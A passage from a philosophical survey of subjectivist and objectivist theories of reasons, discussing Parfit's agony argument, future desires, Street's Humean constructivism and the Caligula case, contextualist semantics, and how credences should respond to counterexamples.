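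Sobel replies, much as he did to Markovits, that Joan's concerns next year are just as much hers as her concerns today, whereas other people's concerns are not. He uses the same point against Nagel's suggestion that whatever justifies moving from the concerns of the moment to those of a whole life may also justify moving to everyone's.

Shemmer objects that a concern can be Joan's without being one she should attend to today. Her birthday in ten years will also be hers, but that gives her no reason to celebrate it now. He admits it would be equally circular for a currentist to assume that only present concerns count. So his objection leaves the principle unjustified but does not show that it is false.

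The appeal to a whole life may also prove too much, because if Joan's future desires count today, her past ones might too. Sobel discusses a child who longs to drive a fire truck when he is 50 but loses interest long before then. Intuitively, he has no reason to drive one at 50. Sobel replies that the transfer principle is compatible with the view that only *now-for-now* desires, which are desires for something at the time one has them, provide reasons in the first place. The child's desire at five was not now-for-now, and the man of 50 does not want to drive the truck, so there is no reason to transfer.

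Shemmer calls this restriction ad hoc and points out that most of our desires, such as wanting ice cream for dessert, concern the future. This example does not seem very damaging, because someone who has lost her appetite by the end of the meal gains nothing from the ice cream. The restriction is much less plausible for a composer who wants people to play her music after she dies. She will not have that desire when it comes true, so on this view it gives her no reason to arrange performances.

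Shemmer's other objection concerns a change of values. Suppose Joan will lose all her intellectual interests in ten years and live only to accumulate money. She sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract her now. A second button would start building her fortune today. The transfer principle implies that she has a reason to press this button as well as the one that prevents the agony. Shemmer doubts that she must work today for a pursuit she finds pointless.

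Sobel admits that conflicts between present and future values need more discussion. He gives the example of a decent man who knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people. Parfit believed that agony gives reasons whatever one thinks of the person who will suffer it. This conflicts with the tempting view that the man's present values can veto his later ones, because a person who despised her future self could then ignore that self's agony. Sobel notes that a narrower principle, covering only reasons to avoid agony, would be enough to answer Parfit, but he supposes that if it is true, something more general explains why. The obvious explanation for treating Joan's two buttons differently is that escaping agony matters more than being rich. An objectivist can say this directly, but a subjectivist would first have to find the difference in the desires themselves, perhaps in how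 strong or well informed they are.

Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, asks what would be left of the case for subjectivism if future desires counted. He lists four popular arguments for it:

- A reason must be able to explain why someone acts.
- A reason must be able to move the person who has it.
- The only intelligible thing we could mean by saying that someone has a reason is that she would be motivated if she deliberated well.
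- The pull that reasons have on us is easier to explain as the pull of desire than as some further feature of the world.

All four connect a person's reasons with what moves her now. If nothing could make Joan care today about next year, the desire she will have then explains nothing she does today and does not motivate her.

Sobel borrows from Korsgaard his answer to the demand that reasons be able to motivate. Williams required only that a reason should move a person who deliberates soundly, so we have to decide what sound deliberation includes before we can apply his test. If it includes caring about one's later concerns, Joan would want to press the button if she deliberated soundly. The transfer principle is then consistent with Williams's requirement, but the requirement becomes much less useful to subjectivists, because a Kantian could use the same reply to say that sound deliberation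 includes caring about other people.

### Desires that depend on what she does

Even if later desires count, Joan's later desires depend on whether she presses the button. Lin (2017) argued in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons* that subjectivists can use future desires to answer Parfit only if they accept an otherwise implausible view about which future desires count.

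Suppose that the only future desires that count are those Joan will actually have. If she is going to press the button, she will never be in agony, so she will never have a desire for it to stop that could give her a reason to press. If she is not going to press the button, she will have that desire, and so she has a reason to press. She therefore has this reason only if she is not going to act on it. Sobel's wording of the transfer principle has this problem because it concerns reasons that a person *will* have. Joan might still have a reason to press if, while comfortable next year, she wanted not to be in pain. But she may be someone who minds pain only while she is feeling it.

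We could instead count every desire that Joan would have under any of her options. Next year's wish for the agony to stop would then count even if she presses the button. But so would desires that she has no reason to acquire. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit imagined offering someone an addictive drug. She would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which she could always have at once. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful. If every possible desire counted, Joan would have a strong reason to accept the drug, since she would satisfy an intense desire every day for the rest of her life.

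A subjectivist might reply that we have reasons to avoid having unsatisfied desires but no reason to create and satisfy new ones. On this view, Joan should press the button and refuse the drug. But suppose she would love a certain piece of music if she heard it, though hearing it would serve none of her present desires. Playing it would create and satisfy a desire to go on listening, so on this view she has no reason to play it.

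Lin has since become more hopeful. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) describes the version of his paper published in 2020. He calls the view that both present and future desires ground reasons *futurist subjectivism*, and thinks it has significant advantages over the version that counts only present desires. He also proposes a way to decide which possible future desires count, and applies it to a similar problem for some idealizing theories. To base Joan's reason to avoid the agony on her wish for it to stop, a futurist theory must still count a desire that she will never have if she avoids the agony.

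### Future reasons that count only sometimes

Shemmer thinks that Parfit, Sobel and the currentists all misdescribe what people believe about the future. Some people give next year's interests nearly as much weight as today's, others give them much less, and the same person may save carefully for retirement and ignore his diet. Uncertainty explains part of this, but people also differ in how much they care about the future, and we do not usually call them irrational for it. The transfer principle does not determine how much weight future reasons should have. The least arbitrary answer would be a form of temporal neutrality, but almost nobody lives by it.

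Shemmer's own theory, Future Looking Subjectivism, starts from the currentist view that all reasons rest on present desires. But he thinks people often misjudge what they presently care about. Temptation, anger, fear and social pressure make a person overestimate how much she cares about some things and underestimate how much she cares about others. More time to think does not help, because she begins with a distorted view of her own concerns.

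Shemmer's example is Ilya, who is 20 and about to spend two weeks on the road with friends. Ilya knows that young drivers have more accidents with friends in the car, and that under social pressure he will underestimate how much he cares about his safety. So he decides in advance to treat his future reasons as very important, and gives this policy what Shemmer calls constitutional protection. If his friends taunt him to drive faster, he will refuse because an accident could cause him agony. He will also give his wish to please them less than its full weight, even if they have hours to argue about it.

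Shemmer compares this with a constitution that legislators can change only by a two-thirds majority. Each vote for changing it has, in effect, three-quarters of the weight it would have if half the votes were enough. Ilya's present desires can still overturn the policy, but they have to be stronger than usual. How much protection a person's future reasons deserve depends on how badly she tends to misjudge her concerns, so Shemmer thinks future reasons count for some people, about some matters, and to varying degrees.

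If Joan were an ordinary person who said at a party that she didn't care about next year's agony, Shemmer could say that she probably does care. She would then have a reason to press the button, and would do well to press it without reconsidering. But Parfit's Joan has deliberated ideally. Nothing distorts her view of what she cares about, and pressing the button would serve none of it. Shemmer's theory, like Street's, therefore gives her no reason of her own to press it. He does allow that it can be rational to follow a protected policy when one's true concerns do not support it, because one is justified in expecting that they do, but an ideally informed Joan would not make that mistake. His theory explains well what is wrong with most people who neglect their futures, but it does not avoid the consequence that Parfit objected to.

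### Chocolate and vanilla

Subjectivists have a challenge of their own, the argument from matters of taste. Suppose one person loves the taste of chocolate and another hates it. The first has a reason to order chocolate ice cream and the second has a reason not to, though they would be tasting the same thing. Since they differ only in what they like, the reason seems to come from the liking. Sobel calls such reasons the thin end of the wedge, because once we admit that desires give reasons in matters of taste, it is harder to explain why they would not do so elsewhere.

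Heathwood, who defends objectivism against this argument, agrees that objectivists cannot plausibly reply that chocolate simply tastes better. A more promising reply is that each person has a reason to order what she will enjoy, because enjoyment is good in itself. Her desire for chocolate is only a sign that she will enjoy it. But this raises the question of what enjoyment is.

Enjoyment does not seem to be a single feeling, since basking in the sun has no obvious sensation in common with solving a Sudoku. It also does not seem to be a property of sensations, as loudness is a property of sounds. Some people cannot bear the scrape of fingernails on a chalkboard and others do not mind it, and neither group is mistaken about the sound. Someone can also grow sick of a perfume that still smells the same to them. Heathwood concludes that to enjoy an experience is to want to be having it while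 one is having it. If he is right, an objectivist who explains Joan's reasons, or anyone's, by appeal to enjoyment seems to rely on desire.

Heathwood gives two replies. The first is that the desire comes too late to help subjectivists. The person at the counter will want the taste of chocolate while she is eating it, and this later desire makes the eating enjoyable. If it gives her a reason to order chocolate, it would do so even if she did not want chocolate now and could not be brought to want it. Heathwood thinks such a reason counts as objectivist, since the four arguments for subjectivism do not support it.

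The second reply is that the desire is only part of what gives her the reason. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that knowledge is good in itself, which suggests that we have a reason to acquire it. A person can know something only if it is true, but Ross's view does not imply that we have a reason to make things true. Similarly, enjoyment consists of an experience and a desire to be having it, and the whole can give a reason although neither part does. Heathwood thinks this also answers Parfit's complaint that subjectivists base reasons on desires that nobody has any reason to have. We have no reason to want the taste of chocolate more than the taste of vanilla, but we have a reason to be having an experience that we want.

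Sobel thinks the reason still comes entirely from the desire. If two people have the same experience and only one of them wants it, only that person had a reason to get it. As long as she wants it, what the experience is like makes no difference. He adds that subjectivists have always thought that what benefits a person is getting what she wants, which is also a combination of a desire and its object. If the combination is not arbitrary in Heathwood's account, it should not be arbitrary in theirs.

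Sobel's first point is weaker than it looks. Two people can hold the same belief, and only the one whose belief is true has knowledge, but that does not make truth the source of her reasons. His second point is harder to answer because Heathwood's combination and the subjectivist's are so similar. Both theories support the same choice at the ice cream counter, and both imply that Joan has a reason to press the button.

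Subjectivists and objectivists can differ about desires for things other than experiences. Sobel thinks our desires about present sensations have authority because we know so well what we want, and that other desires also have authority if we are well enough informed about their objects. Gibbard's anorexic is as well informed as anyone could be, so on this view she has a reason to starve. An objectivist who counts enjoyment as a source of reasons, but not the satisfaction of other desires, can deny this, since the woman may not enjoy being thin. But Heathwood argues that objectivists can accept the theory that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants while she still wants it. An objectivist who accepts that theory must also accept that the woman gains something by becoming thin, and that this gives her some reason to go on starving.

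## Accepting the eccentrics: Humean constructivism

Most subjectivists are reluctant to say that Gibbard's anorexic has reason to starve. Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, willingly accepts this, and also accepts that Caligula has reason to torture. She thinks these verdicts sound outrageous mainly because we have not worked out what such people would have to be like.

### What it is to value something

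Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that constructivism should be defined by a standpoint, not by a procedure. Many constructivists in ethics describe a procedure, such as Rawls's choice of principles by people who do not know their own place in society, and count its results as correct. Street's standpoint, the "practical point of view", belongs to any creature that takes some things to be good or bad, worthy or worthless, or to call for one response rather than another, even if the creature does not reflect. A man who jumps back from the kerb as a lorry passes treats the lorry as a reason to jump, though he has no time to put this into words.

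Valuing something is more than wanting it. A man trying to give up smoking may badly want a cigarette while seeing no reason to have one. It also isn't odd for him to want one but have no wish to walk to the shop. But suppose a woman claims to have conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, knows she can do so only by flying, and insists she has no reason to fly. Street holds that she has not really judged that she has reason to go to Rome. Part of valuing an end is judging the necessary means worth taking, just as part of being a triangle is having three sides.

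Another traveller doesn't know that flying is the only way to get there in time, but she still has a reason to fly, just as Caligula had a reason to get the poison he had never heard of. According to Street, this is because she has implicitly judged the means worth taking by valuing the end, so she is wrong by her own standards if she denies that she has a reason to fly. Street treats logical consistency in the same way: if someone knowingly contradicts herself about what she ought to do, she has not made either of the two contradictory judgments.

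When two genuine judgments turn out to conflict, the deeper one takes precedence. Street's example is someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, which she is allergic to. In any ordinary person, the judgment about a long life supports many of her other judgments and draws support from them, while little depends on the judgment about the chili. So she ought not to eat the chili, even if she doesn't know about the nuts.

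These standards are formal in that they describe what valuing anything involves, without assuming that any particular thing is valuable. Street then claims that a statement about a person's reasons is made true solely by following from within that person's practical point of view, given the non-normative facts.

Street's main argument for this claim comes from evolution. Parents who treated a child's hunger as a reason to feed it left more descendants than parents who did not, and natural selection has shaped many of our other values in similar ways. If truths about reasons did not depend on what anyone values, it would be a remarkable coincidence that selection pushed us towards them. If our reasons come from our values, there is no coincidence to explain. Objectivists can answer that evolution also gave us the ability to reason, which we can use to correct the values we started with. But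 Sepielli, who rejects Street's kind of view, concedes in *How Relativism Got Meta* that the argument has some force.

### How Caligula gets his reason

Street has her own version of Rawls's grass-counter, called Ann. She values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator, and Street holds that she has one. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, examine how Street could derive such a conclusion, using what she wrote about a stamp collector named Ben. The same steps produce a reason for Caligula:

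1. The nature of valuing implies that a creature's reasons depend on its own values. It has a reason to do whatever those values, together with the facts, commit it to doing.
2. So any creature that values the suffering of others above everything else, and has no deeper value opposed to it, has reason to take the necessary means to as much suffering as possible.
3. Caligula is such a creature.
4. He will cause less suffering than he could unless he has a certain prisoner racked.
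5. So Caligula has a reason to have the prisoner racked.

The first step is Street's theory, and the second applies it to one kind of creature. The third and fourth are matters of fact, which anyone could check without approving of cruelty. An objector who accepts the first step has no other step to reject, because the second only applies it, the story stipulates the third, and the fourth is a fact about racks. If we replace Caligula with a philanthropist, the same reasoning shows that she has a reason to free the prisoner.

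Schwartz and Velasco object that Street conflates two meanings of "follows". When Ann thinks about her counting, she thinks about grass and calculators, not her own reasons. She ends up intending to buy a calculator, not concluding that she has a reason to buy one. To reach that conclusion, someone has to reason about Ann from outside, using ordinary logic and facts about what she values. But then the practical point of view, which was supposed to make constructivism distinctive, plays no part in the reasoning.

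They repair the definition by saying that "Caligula ought to rack the prisoner" is true if the intention to rack the prisoner, rather than the statement itself, follows from his own aims and beliefs by the rules of practical reasoning. Usually more than one action would serve a person's aims. Someone who wants to reach a distant city, for example, can walk, hitchhike or drive. So they suggest a looser sense of "ought", on which a person ought to choose the option that ranks highest by her own values and beliefs. In this sense, Caligula ought to take the post in the grain office if he could cause more misery there than in the dungeon.

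The repair also clarifies what accepting the conclusion commits someone to. Schwartz and Velasco compare statements about what a person ought to do with statements about what follows from an argument's premises. A logician can say that a claim follows from premises she thinks are false. Similarly, a critic who says that Caligula ought, in Schwartz and Velasco's sense, to rack the prisoner is reporting what follows from Caligula's aims and need not share any of them.

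### What acceptance involves

Street's best-known remark about accepting an eccentric concerns the anorexic. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes the passage, in which Street imagines talking to her for a long time and establishing that she is perfectly consistent, has no illusions about the facts, and has no deeper commitment that would make thinness an unworthy thing to value. At that point, Street writes, we might tell her to go for it: "I guess you should do whatever floats your boat".

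Street's theory allows that an ideally coherent Caligula can have reason to torture people, but it also allows everyone else to have reasons of their own. Nearly all of us value people's not being tortured, so we have reason to hide his victims, lock him up and, if nothing else will stop him, kill him. We can still call him dangerous and cruel, and he would not dispute that he is cruel. He has reason to bribe the guards and escape, and the theory provides no further standard for deciding whether his reasons or ours should win.

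On Humean constructivism, critics of a coherent sadist cannot say that he would stop if he thought harder, or that his victims' pain already gives him a reason that he ignores. Arguing with him is therefore pointless, except about how to achieve his aims. They can threaten him with the prospect of causing less suffering later, or bribe him with the chance to cause more.

How much this matters depends on what blame requires. If blaming people means faulting them for ignoring reasons they had, then we cannot blame Caligula, and our hostility to him is more like hostility to a man-eating tiger. A Humean constructivist can reply that blame depends on the blamer's standards. Maclure (2020), who defends a version of Street's view in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, points out that a person can refuse to regard others as equals or can abuse his children, but he then violates ethical and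 legal norms, and others will hold him blameworthy. He can be sent to prison for violating those norms whether or not he accepts them.

Real torturers are rarely like Caligula. Imagine a prison guard who beats inmates because he enjoys it. He falsely believes that they feel less pain than he does. He still resents the officer who humiliated him as a recruit, and he loves his daughter and wants her to think well of him. His judgment that the beatings are worth it conflicts with other judgments that far more of his life depends on, much as wanting the chili conflicts with wanting a long life. Street's theory then implies that he has reason to stop and is wrong about his own reasons, and most of the guard's critics would agree.

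But a person's deeper judgments can favour cruelty. If a man's rank, friendships and self-respect all come from running a persecution, a moment of pity for one prisoner may be the shallow judgment, and Street's rule then favours the persecution. How often the theory supports a cruel person therefore depends on how the values of actual cruel people fit together, which a philosopher cannot settle by imagining guards. Street's case does not rest on such people being rare. She accepts that a theory of value "must prove itself in its handling of hypothetical cases", and she complains that philosophers have paid the eccentrics too little attention.

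Street's defence is that the verdicts become less shocking as we fill in the details, as she did with Indy, whose calm on Tuesdays makes his choices intelligible. The anorexic also becomes easier to accept, at least for readers who think that people may throw away their own lives. Detail seems to help much less with Caligula. The better we imagine him, with every ordinary motive removed, the less human he seems, and we may stop expecting him to share our reasons. But his victims still seem just as human, and readers who thought that their pain gave him a reason to stop have seen nothing that should change their minds.

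### Too many reasons and too few

Critics commonly object that constructivism implies that Caligula has a reason to torture, and also that it implies that people lack reasons they do have. Suppose a bystander could save a drowning child without risk or sacrifice, but nothing he values implies that he should. The theory then implies that he has no reason to save the child.

Street can say that almost nobody fits the description of the bystander, as she does of people who claim not to care about future agony. He has probably wanted strangers to help him at some time, and thought badly of those who didn't. If so, he already judges that people in trouble give others a reason to help, so by his own judgment he has a reason to wade in.

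The indifferent bystander may still be the harder case for Street. Caligula has to organize his whole life around a single bizarre end, which is why we don't meet people like him. The bystander only has to lack concern for people he doesn't know. He can have a job, hobbies and a few friends, and be as coherent as most people. If he never asks for help, or thinks of help as a favour that nobody has any reason to do him, his judgments don't imply that he has a reason to help the child. Actual people come closer to this than to Caligula, so the theory probably fails to give people a reason to help far more often than it gives them a reason to do something monstrous.

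Street can give the same reply here as before. The rest of us have reason to shout at him, pull him into the water, or pass laws that punish people who let children drown. Such a law would also give him a reason of his own to save the child, since he presumably does not want to be fined, but on her view that reason would come from the fine and not from the child.

### When a person's judgments cancel out

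A coherent eccentric has definite reasons, but *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that a sufficiently muddled person may have none. A café customer judges that she ought to have something for lunch, that she ought to choose the soup over the salad, and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup, though she knows she cannot have both. She accepts the two conflicting judgments at the same time and in full awareness, so by Street's standards she has made neither. She recognizes that both dishes are tasty, filling and cheap, but does not regard these facts as reasons to order them. The theory therefore implies that she has no reason to order either dish.

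Street's rule about depth does not help, since little depends on either judgment. Her rule about means does not help either. The customer's judgment that she ought to have lunch is perfectly good, but the rule covers only necessary means, and she could have the salad instead of the soup.

Street could extend the rule to sufficient means, so that a person has some reason to do anything that would achieve her end. But killing herself would end a person's hunger, and the philosopher John Broome has denied that hunger gives anyone a reason to do that. Defenders of the extended rule reply that it does give her a reason, but one so weak that it sounds false to mention it. The paper argues that this reply is especially awkward for Street, because her theory derives a person's reasons from that person's own judgments. Someone who loves her life may judge firmly and deeply that she has no reason at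 all to kill herself, and the extended rule would override that judgment because she wants to stop being hungry.

Street might add an exception, so that a person has no reason to take a sufficient means if she judges that she has no reason to take it. But according to the paper, there is no principled ground for allowing this exception for sufficient means and not for necessary ones. If we allow it for both, the traveller who doesn't realize that she must fly, and so sees no reason to, loses her reason to fly and therefore her reason to go to Rome. The rule about means was meant to prevent this.

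Schwartz and Velasco's proposed ranking may offer a solution. If we rank the customer's options by how well each satisfies all her values, the soup and the salad tie for first place and suicide comes last. She ought to order one of the two, and it doesn't matter which. This is a sensible answer about what to do, but it doesn't explain why the taste of the soup is a reason to order it when she doesn't think so.

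Caligula is too coherent for the objection to apply to him, but it does bear on the prison guard. Street's defenders want to say that real torturers are mistaken by their own standards, which assumes that resolving the conflicts among their values would lead them to reject cruelty. Suppose the guard consciously judges both that he ought to beat a prisoner and that he ought not to, and the two judgments are about equally deep. Street's standards may then rule out both. Barros proposes that an agent is the coherent set of her values, partly to explain which of a person's attitudes represent her point of view. But the guard may have two coherent sets of values, one that includes the cruelty and one that doesn't, and we would still have to decide which set he is.

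### Whether the standards are really formal

Street claims to assume nothing about what is worth valuing, and critics of constructivism often doubt such claims. Philosophy Etc (2009), a philosophy blog, accuses Rawls of presupposing reasonableness in a supposedly neutral political theory. Street avoids this by treating her standards as part of valuing. According to the blog, Street holds that the woman who sees no reason to fly to Rome has failed to be a rational agent at all. If Street said that the woman had made a mistake about reasons, we could ask where the norm against that mistake came from.

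This seems right about means, since the woman doesn't seem to take herself to have any reason to go to Rome. It is less convincing about depth. Suppose a man abandons an ambition of thirty years for an idea he had at breakfast, and judges that the idea gives him the better reason. He seems to value both. If the ambition gives him the better reason whatever he thinks, the theory gives more weight to settled values than to sudden ones, and a person could reject that weighting and still value things. Street can answer that a judgment is deeper when more of the man's other judgments support it, so following the whim goes against more of what he himself thinks. But whether a person should go by how many of his judgments support something, or by how strongly one of them strikes him today, seems to be a substantive question about how to live.

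The choice of rule doesn't affect Caligula, who has only one value and so nothing to rank, but it matters for the persecutor who feels a moment of pity. A rule that gave priority to the vivid new judgment would sometimes favour mercy and sometimes a sudden wish to hurt someone.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) raises a different question, whether Street has explained what a reason is. If to value something is to take it as giving a reason, and reasons are whatever follows from valuing, the explanation seems circular. On the blog's reconstruction, Street answers by combining the experience of valuing, which she treats as basic, with the relations among a person's judgments. The blog finds this unpersuasive and suggests adding an evolutionary and physiological account of how the experience came about. That would explain why some creatures take things to be reasons, but not what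 they take those things to be. Street probably thinks we already know that from experiences such as jumping out of the way of a lorry.

### Relying on more than one person's values

Some philosophers want to keep the link between reasons and valuing without giving Caligula a reason to torture. They usually try to do this by no longer relying on one person's values.

Dale Dorsey's *A Puzzle for Constructivism and How to Solve It* (2012) concerns views such as Street's, according to the directory PhilPeople. Dorsey has since proposed a "perfectionist" Humean constructivism, on which people's reasons depend on humanity's shared evaluative nature and not on each individual's attitudes. The theory includes what he calls a minimal core. Barros describes this as a much less ambitious step towards Korsgaard's position. If concern about other people's pain belongs to our shared nature, a human Caligula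 has reason to leave his victims alone, although nothing in his own outlook implies that he does.

Dorsey would have to say what the shared nature contains, which is not obvious, since human beings have filled arenas to watch people die. He must also explain why Caligula should be guided by it. Caligula can admit that human beings typically care about one another and reply that he isn't typical, just as a left-handed person can admit that most people write with the right hand. Barros concludes that neither Korsgaard nor Dorsey has a good enough argument, and that Humean constructivists must accept the unwelcome consequences. A coherent torturer from another species would not share human nature, but Dorsey could reasonably accept that, since few people have firm convictions about what aliens have reason to do.

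Street has moved a little in the same direction. In 2016 she argued that one conclusion about reasons does follow from every possible agent's point of view, because every creature that becomes attached to things faces the problem of losing them. She previously held that no such conclusion follows from the nature of valuing alone, and she still thinks that most of what human beings have in common is contingent.

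Maclure relies on shared history instead of shared nature. He compares values to money and soccer tournaments, which exist only because of what people believe and do, but no individual can abolish them by changing his mind. Natural selection gave human beings the beginnings of morality, which he thinks people then developed through their practices, especially by disagreeing and demanding justice. He concludes that no one person can make us give up the equal dignity of human beings, and that he can hardly imagine our losing it except by force.

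Maclure denies that this makes morality a matter of majority opinion. He thinks we should justify a moral judgment by its fit with our other considered judgments, both general and particular. On assisted dying, for example, he would ask which view fits best with patients' right to refuse life-saving treatment, the criticism of aggressive care for the dying, and the wide acceptance of sedating terminally ill patients into a coma. Any society that already condemns cruelty can use this method to condemn Caligula with confidence. But the method leaves open what to think of a society of Caligulas whose considered judgments also fit together.

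Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, brings Humean constructivism closer to Gibbard's expressivism. Roughly, when we judge that Caligula ought to stop, we are expressing an attitude rather than describing where his values lead. The attitude has survived our scrutiny, and we share it with others who want to live together on terms they can defend to one another. Lenman can therefore condemn Caligula without finding a mistake in him, as Gibbard can. For the same reason, he gives Caligula nothing that would change his mind.

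### Whose values make "he ought not to" true

Someone who accepts that Caligula has reason to torture may still want to say, truly, that he ought not to. Barros thinks a Humean constructivist can do this, and recommends a view from the philosophy of language called non-indexical contextualism.

An indexical is a word such as "I" or "here", which refers to different things when different people use it. If "ought" were an indexical, my saying "Caligula ought not to torture" would mean something like "my values oppose his torturing". Caligula could agree with that, so we would not be disagreeing. On the non-indexical version, the sentence means the same whoever says it, but its truth depends on the speaker's values. Some philosophers think of time in this way. Two people who say "The shop is open", one at noon and one at midnight, say the same thing about the shop, but only the first says something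 true. Similarly, on the non-indexical version, if Caligula denies that he ought not to torture, he contradicts his critic, yet both speak truly.

John MacFarlane developed a stronger kind of relativism, on which a claim's truth depends on the values of whoever is assessing it. On this view, the critic can add that what Caligula says is false. The following table compares these views with Street's, taking "ought" in her case to mean "has most reason to".

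| View | Whose values matter | Our claim "Caligula ought not to torture" | His claim "I ought to torture", as we assess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Caligula's, whoever is speaking | False | True |
| Indexical contextualism | The speaker's, as part of what he means | True | True, and it does not contradict ours |
| Non-indexical contextualism | The speaker's | True | True, though it contradicts ours |
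| Assessment relativism | Those of whoever is assessing the claim | True | False |

A constructivist could keep Street's account for claims about what a person has reason to do and use one of the others for moral claims. The sentence critics wanted would then be true when they said it. But they probably wanted it because they thought it identified a reason for Caligula himself not to torture, and none of these views provides one.

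Objectivists often argue that ordinary people talk about morality as if there were a single truth about it. Barros suspects that people care more about getting a definite answer than about getting one that holds for every agent. He admits that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes this.

Sepielli objects to relativism with an example in which a man called Frenchie assaults a woman called Lily Belle. He finds it weird that the moral quality of the assault should depend, at bottom, on what somebody in another time and place thinks, and not on the two people involved. A relativist can answer that the distant judge does not make the assault wrong. By the judge's values, it is wrong because of what it does to Lily Belle, and it would still have been wrong if nobody had ever heard of it. The judge's values explain only why he speaks truly when he calls it wrong.

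Street's theory does not give this power to a distant judge, but she needs another reply, because on her view Lily Belle's pain gives Frenchie a reason to stop only if something he values, perhaps without noticing, makes her pain count.

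## When a counterexample refutes a theory

Objectivists agree with Street that the theory that a person's reasons depend only on her own values implies that a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. Objectivists deny that he has such a reason and so reject the theory, while Street accepts the theory and concludes that he does. Both inferences are valid, so logic alone cannot settle whether to give up the theory or the judgment that Caligula has no such reason.

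Philosophers call keeping the theory "biting the bullet" and rejecting it a "reductio". Despite the two names, people who keep the theory and people who reject it may use the same method of argument and differ only in how sure they were of each claim before they noticed the conflict.

### Dividing up the doubt

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Suppose a student has a credence of 0.6 in subjectivism and 0.9 in the judgment that Caligula has no reason to torture anyone, then notices that the two cannot both be true. Coherent credences in two such claims add up to at most 1. Hers add up to 1.5, so she must lower them by at least 0.5 in total. She can coherently lower only her credence in the theory, to 0.1, or only her credence in the judgment, to 0.4, or split the reduction between them.

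One natural way to choose is to suppose that her two opinions were independent until she noticed the conflict. Her credences in the four possible combinations were then:

| | Caligula has no reason to torture | Caligula has a reason to torture |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism is true | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Subjectivism is false | 0.36 | 0.04 |

She now knows that the combination she gave a credence of 0.54 is impossible. Her credences in the others add up to 0.46, so she divides each by 0.46 to make them add up to 1. Her credence in subjectivism falls to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13, and her credence in the judgment falls to 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78. Her credence falls much more in the claim she was less sure of. For subjectivism to end up more likely than not, her credence in the judgment would have had to start below one third.

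A convinced Humean who starts with a credence of 0.95 in the theory and 0.6 in the judgment can do the same calculation and end at 0.88 for the theory. So two people can reason equally well about Caligula and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the starting credences. The calculation also applies only to someone who hasn't yet taken Caligula into account. A philosopher who became a subjectivist after years of thinking about such people would count the case twice if she lowered her credence again.

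The Humean's credence in the judgment falls to 0.07, not zero, so she may still feel the pull of the example. Parfit treated this kind of unease as a sign of insincerity. According to Schroeder (2016), in *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, Parfit wrote that Schroeder did not seem to accept his own theory, because Schroeder had admitted the force of apparent counterexamples and then tried to explain it away. Schroeder calls this paltry evidence, and the arithmetic supports him, since someone can believe a theory and still find one of its consequences hard to accept.

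### Three eccentrics and one intuition

Critics of subjectivism usually bring up several eccentrics, and each one may seem to strengthen the case against it. Suppose the student is also 0.9 confident that the anorexic has no reason to starve and that the man who never minds Tuesdays has no reason to choose agony. If her three judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are false is 0.001. Subjectivism is true only if all three are false, so her credence in it falls from 0.6 to about 0.0015.

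But all three judgments may come from a single intuition, such as that some things are not worth wanting. If so, they are true or false together, and her credence after considering all three eccentrics is 0.13, the same as after considering Caligula alone.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 0.08 chance that her intuition misleads her about all such people, and a small further chance of a separate mistake about each, so that her credence in each judgment is still 0.9. Caligula alone then lowers her credence in subjectivism to 0.13. The other two lower it only to 0.11, and thirty more eccentrics would leave it at 0.11.

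Caligula's case depends on whether other people's pain gives him a reason, the anorexic's on whether her own life does, and the Tuesday man's on whether his own agony does, so someone could be right about one and wrong about another. But critics reach all three judgments in the same way, by removing every ordinary fault from an imaginary person and asking whether something is still wrong. If that method is unreliable, it is unreliable in all three cases. An objection that doesn't use it should therefore count for more than a fourth case of the same kind. The café customer in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* is an example, since we don't need to be horrified by her to doubt that she lacks a reason to order the soup.

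### Cruelty, illness and irrationality

A subjectivist can try to lower the student's 0.9 by arguing that she has misdescribed her own reaction. She thinks Caligula is cruel and the anorexic is ill, and she calls both "irrational" because it is a common term of criticism. Rawls's grass-counter offers some support for this, since the man is neither cruel nor obviously ill, and Rawls accepted that counting grass was good for him.

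No published experiment seems to test this explanation on ordinary people. The surveys of time bias asked people when they would want a pain to happen, and the surveys of psychiatrists asked whether patients could make decisions. A useful experiment would ask the same people separately whether Caligula is cruel, whether he is disturbed, whether his aims conflict, and whether he has any reason to stop. It would also need to check that they believed he was coherent.

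Objectivists can drop the word "irrational". Parfit's agony argument requires only that Joan has a reason to press the button, and Joan is neither cruel nor ill. They can also explain why the reaction weakens in the grass-counter's case, because they think agony gives people reasons but don't claim that grass does. The comparison therefore fits their view as well as the subjectivist's. It is more awkward for an objectivist who thinks the grass-counter has a strong reason to take up something better.

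### Whether readers imagine the case as described

Street thinks that people who find the eccentrics irrational have not imagined them fully. Research on fiction suggests one obstacle to imagining them. Stokes observes in *The Evaluative Character of Imaginative Resistance* that readers easily imagine a pig that talks or tells the future, but sometimes resist when a story requires them to imagine that torturing innocent people is good. He traces this resistance to the evaluative character of what they have to imagine. To see the world as Caligula does, a reader would have to find torture attractive, and most readers cannot or will not. Their judgment that he has no reason to torture may come from this resistance.

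An objectivist can reply that readers don't need to share Caligula's outlook. A teetotaller can understand that a drinker wants whisky without wanting any himself. The question is whether the prisoner's agony counts against torturing him on the rack, and readers can easily imagine the prisoner.

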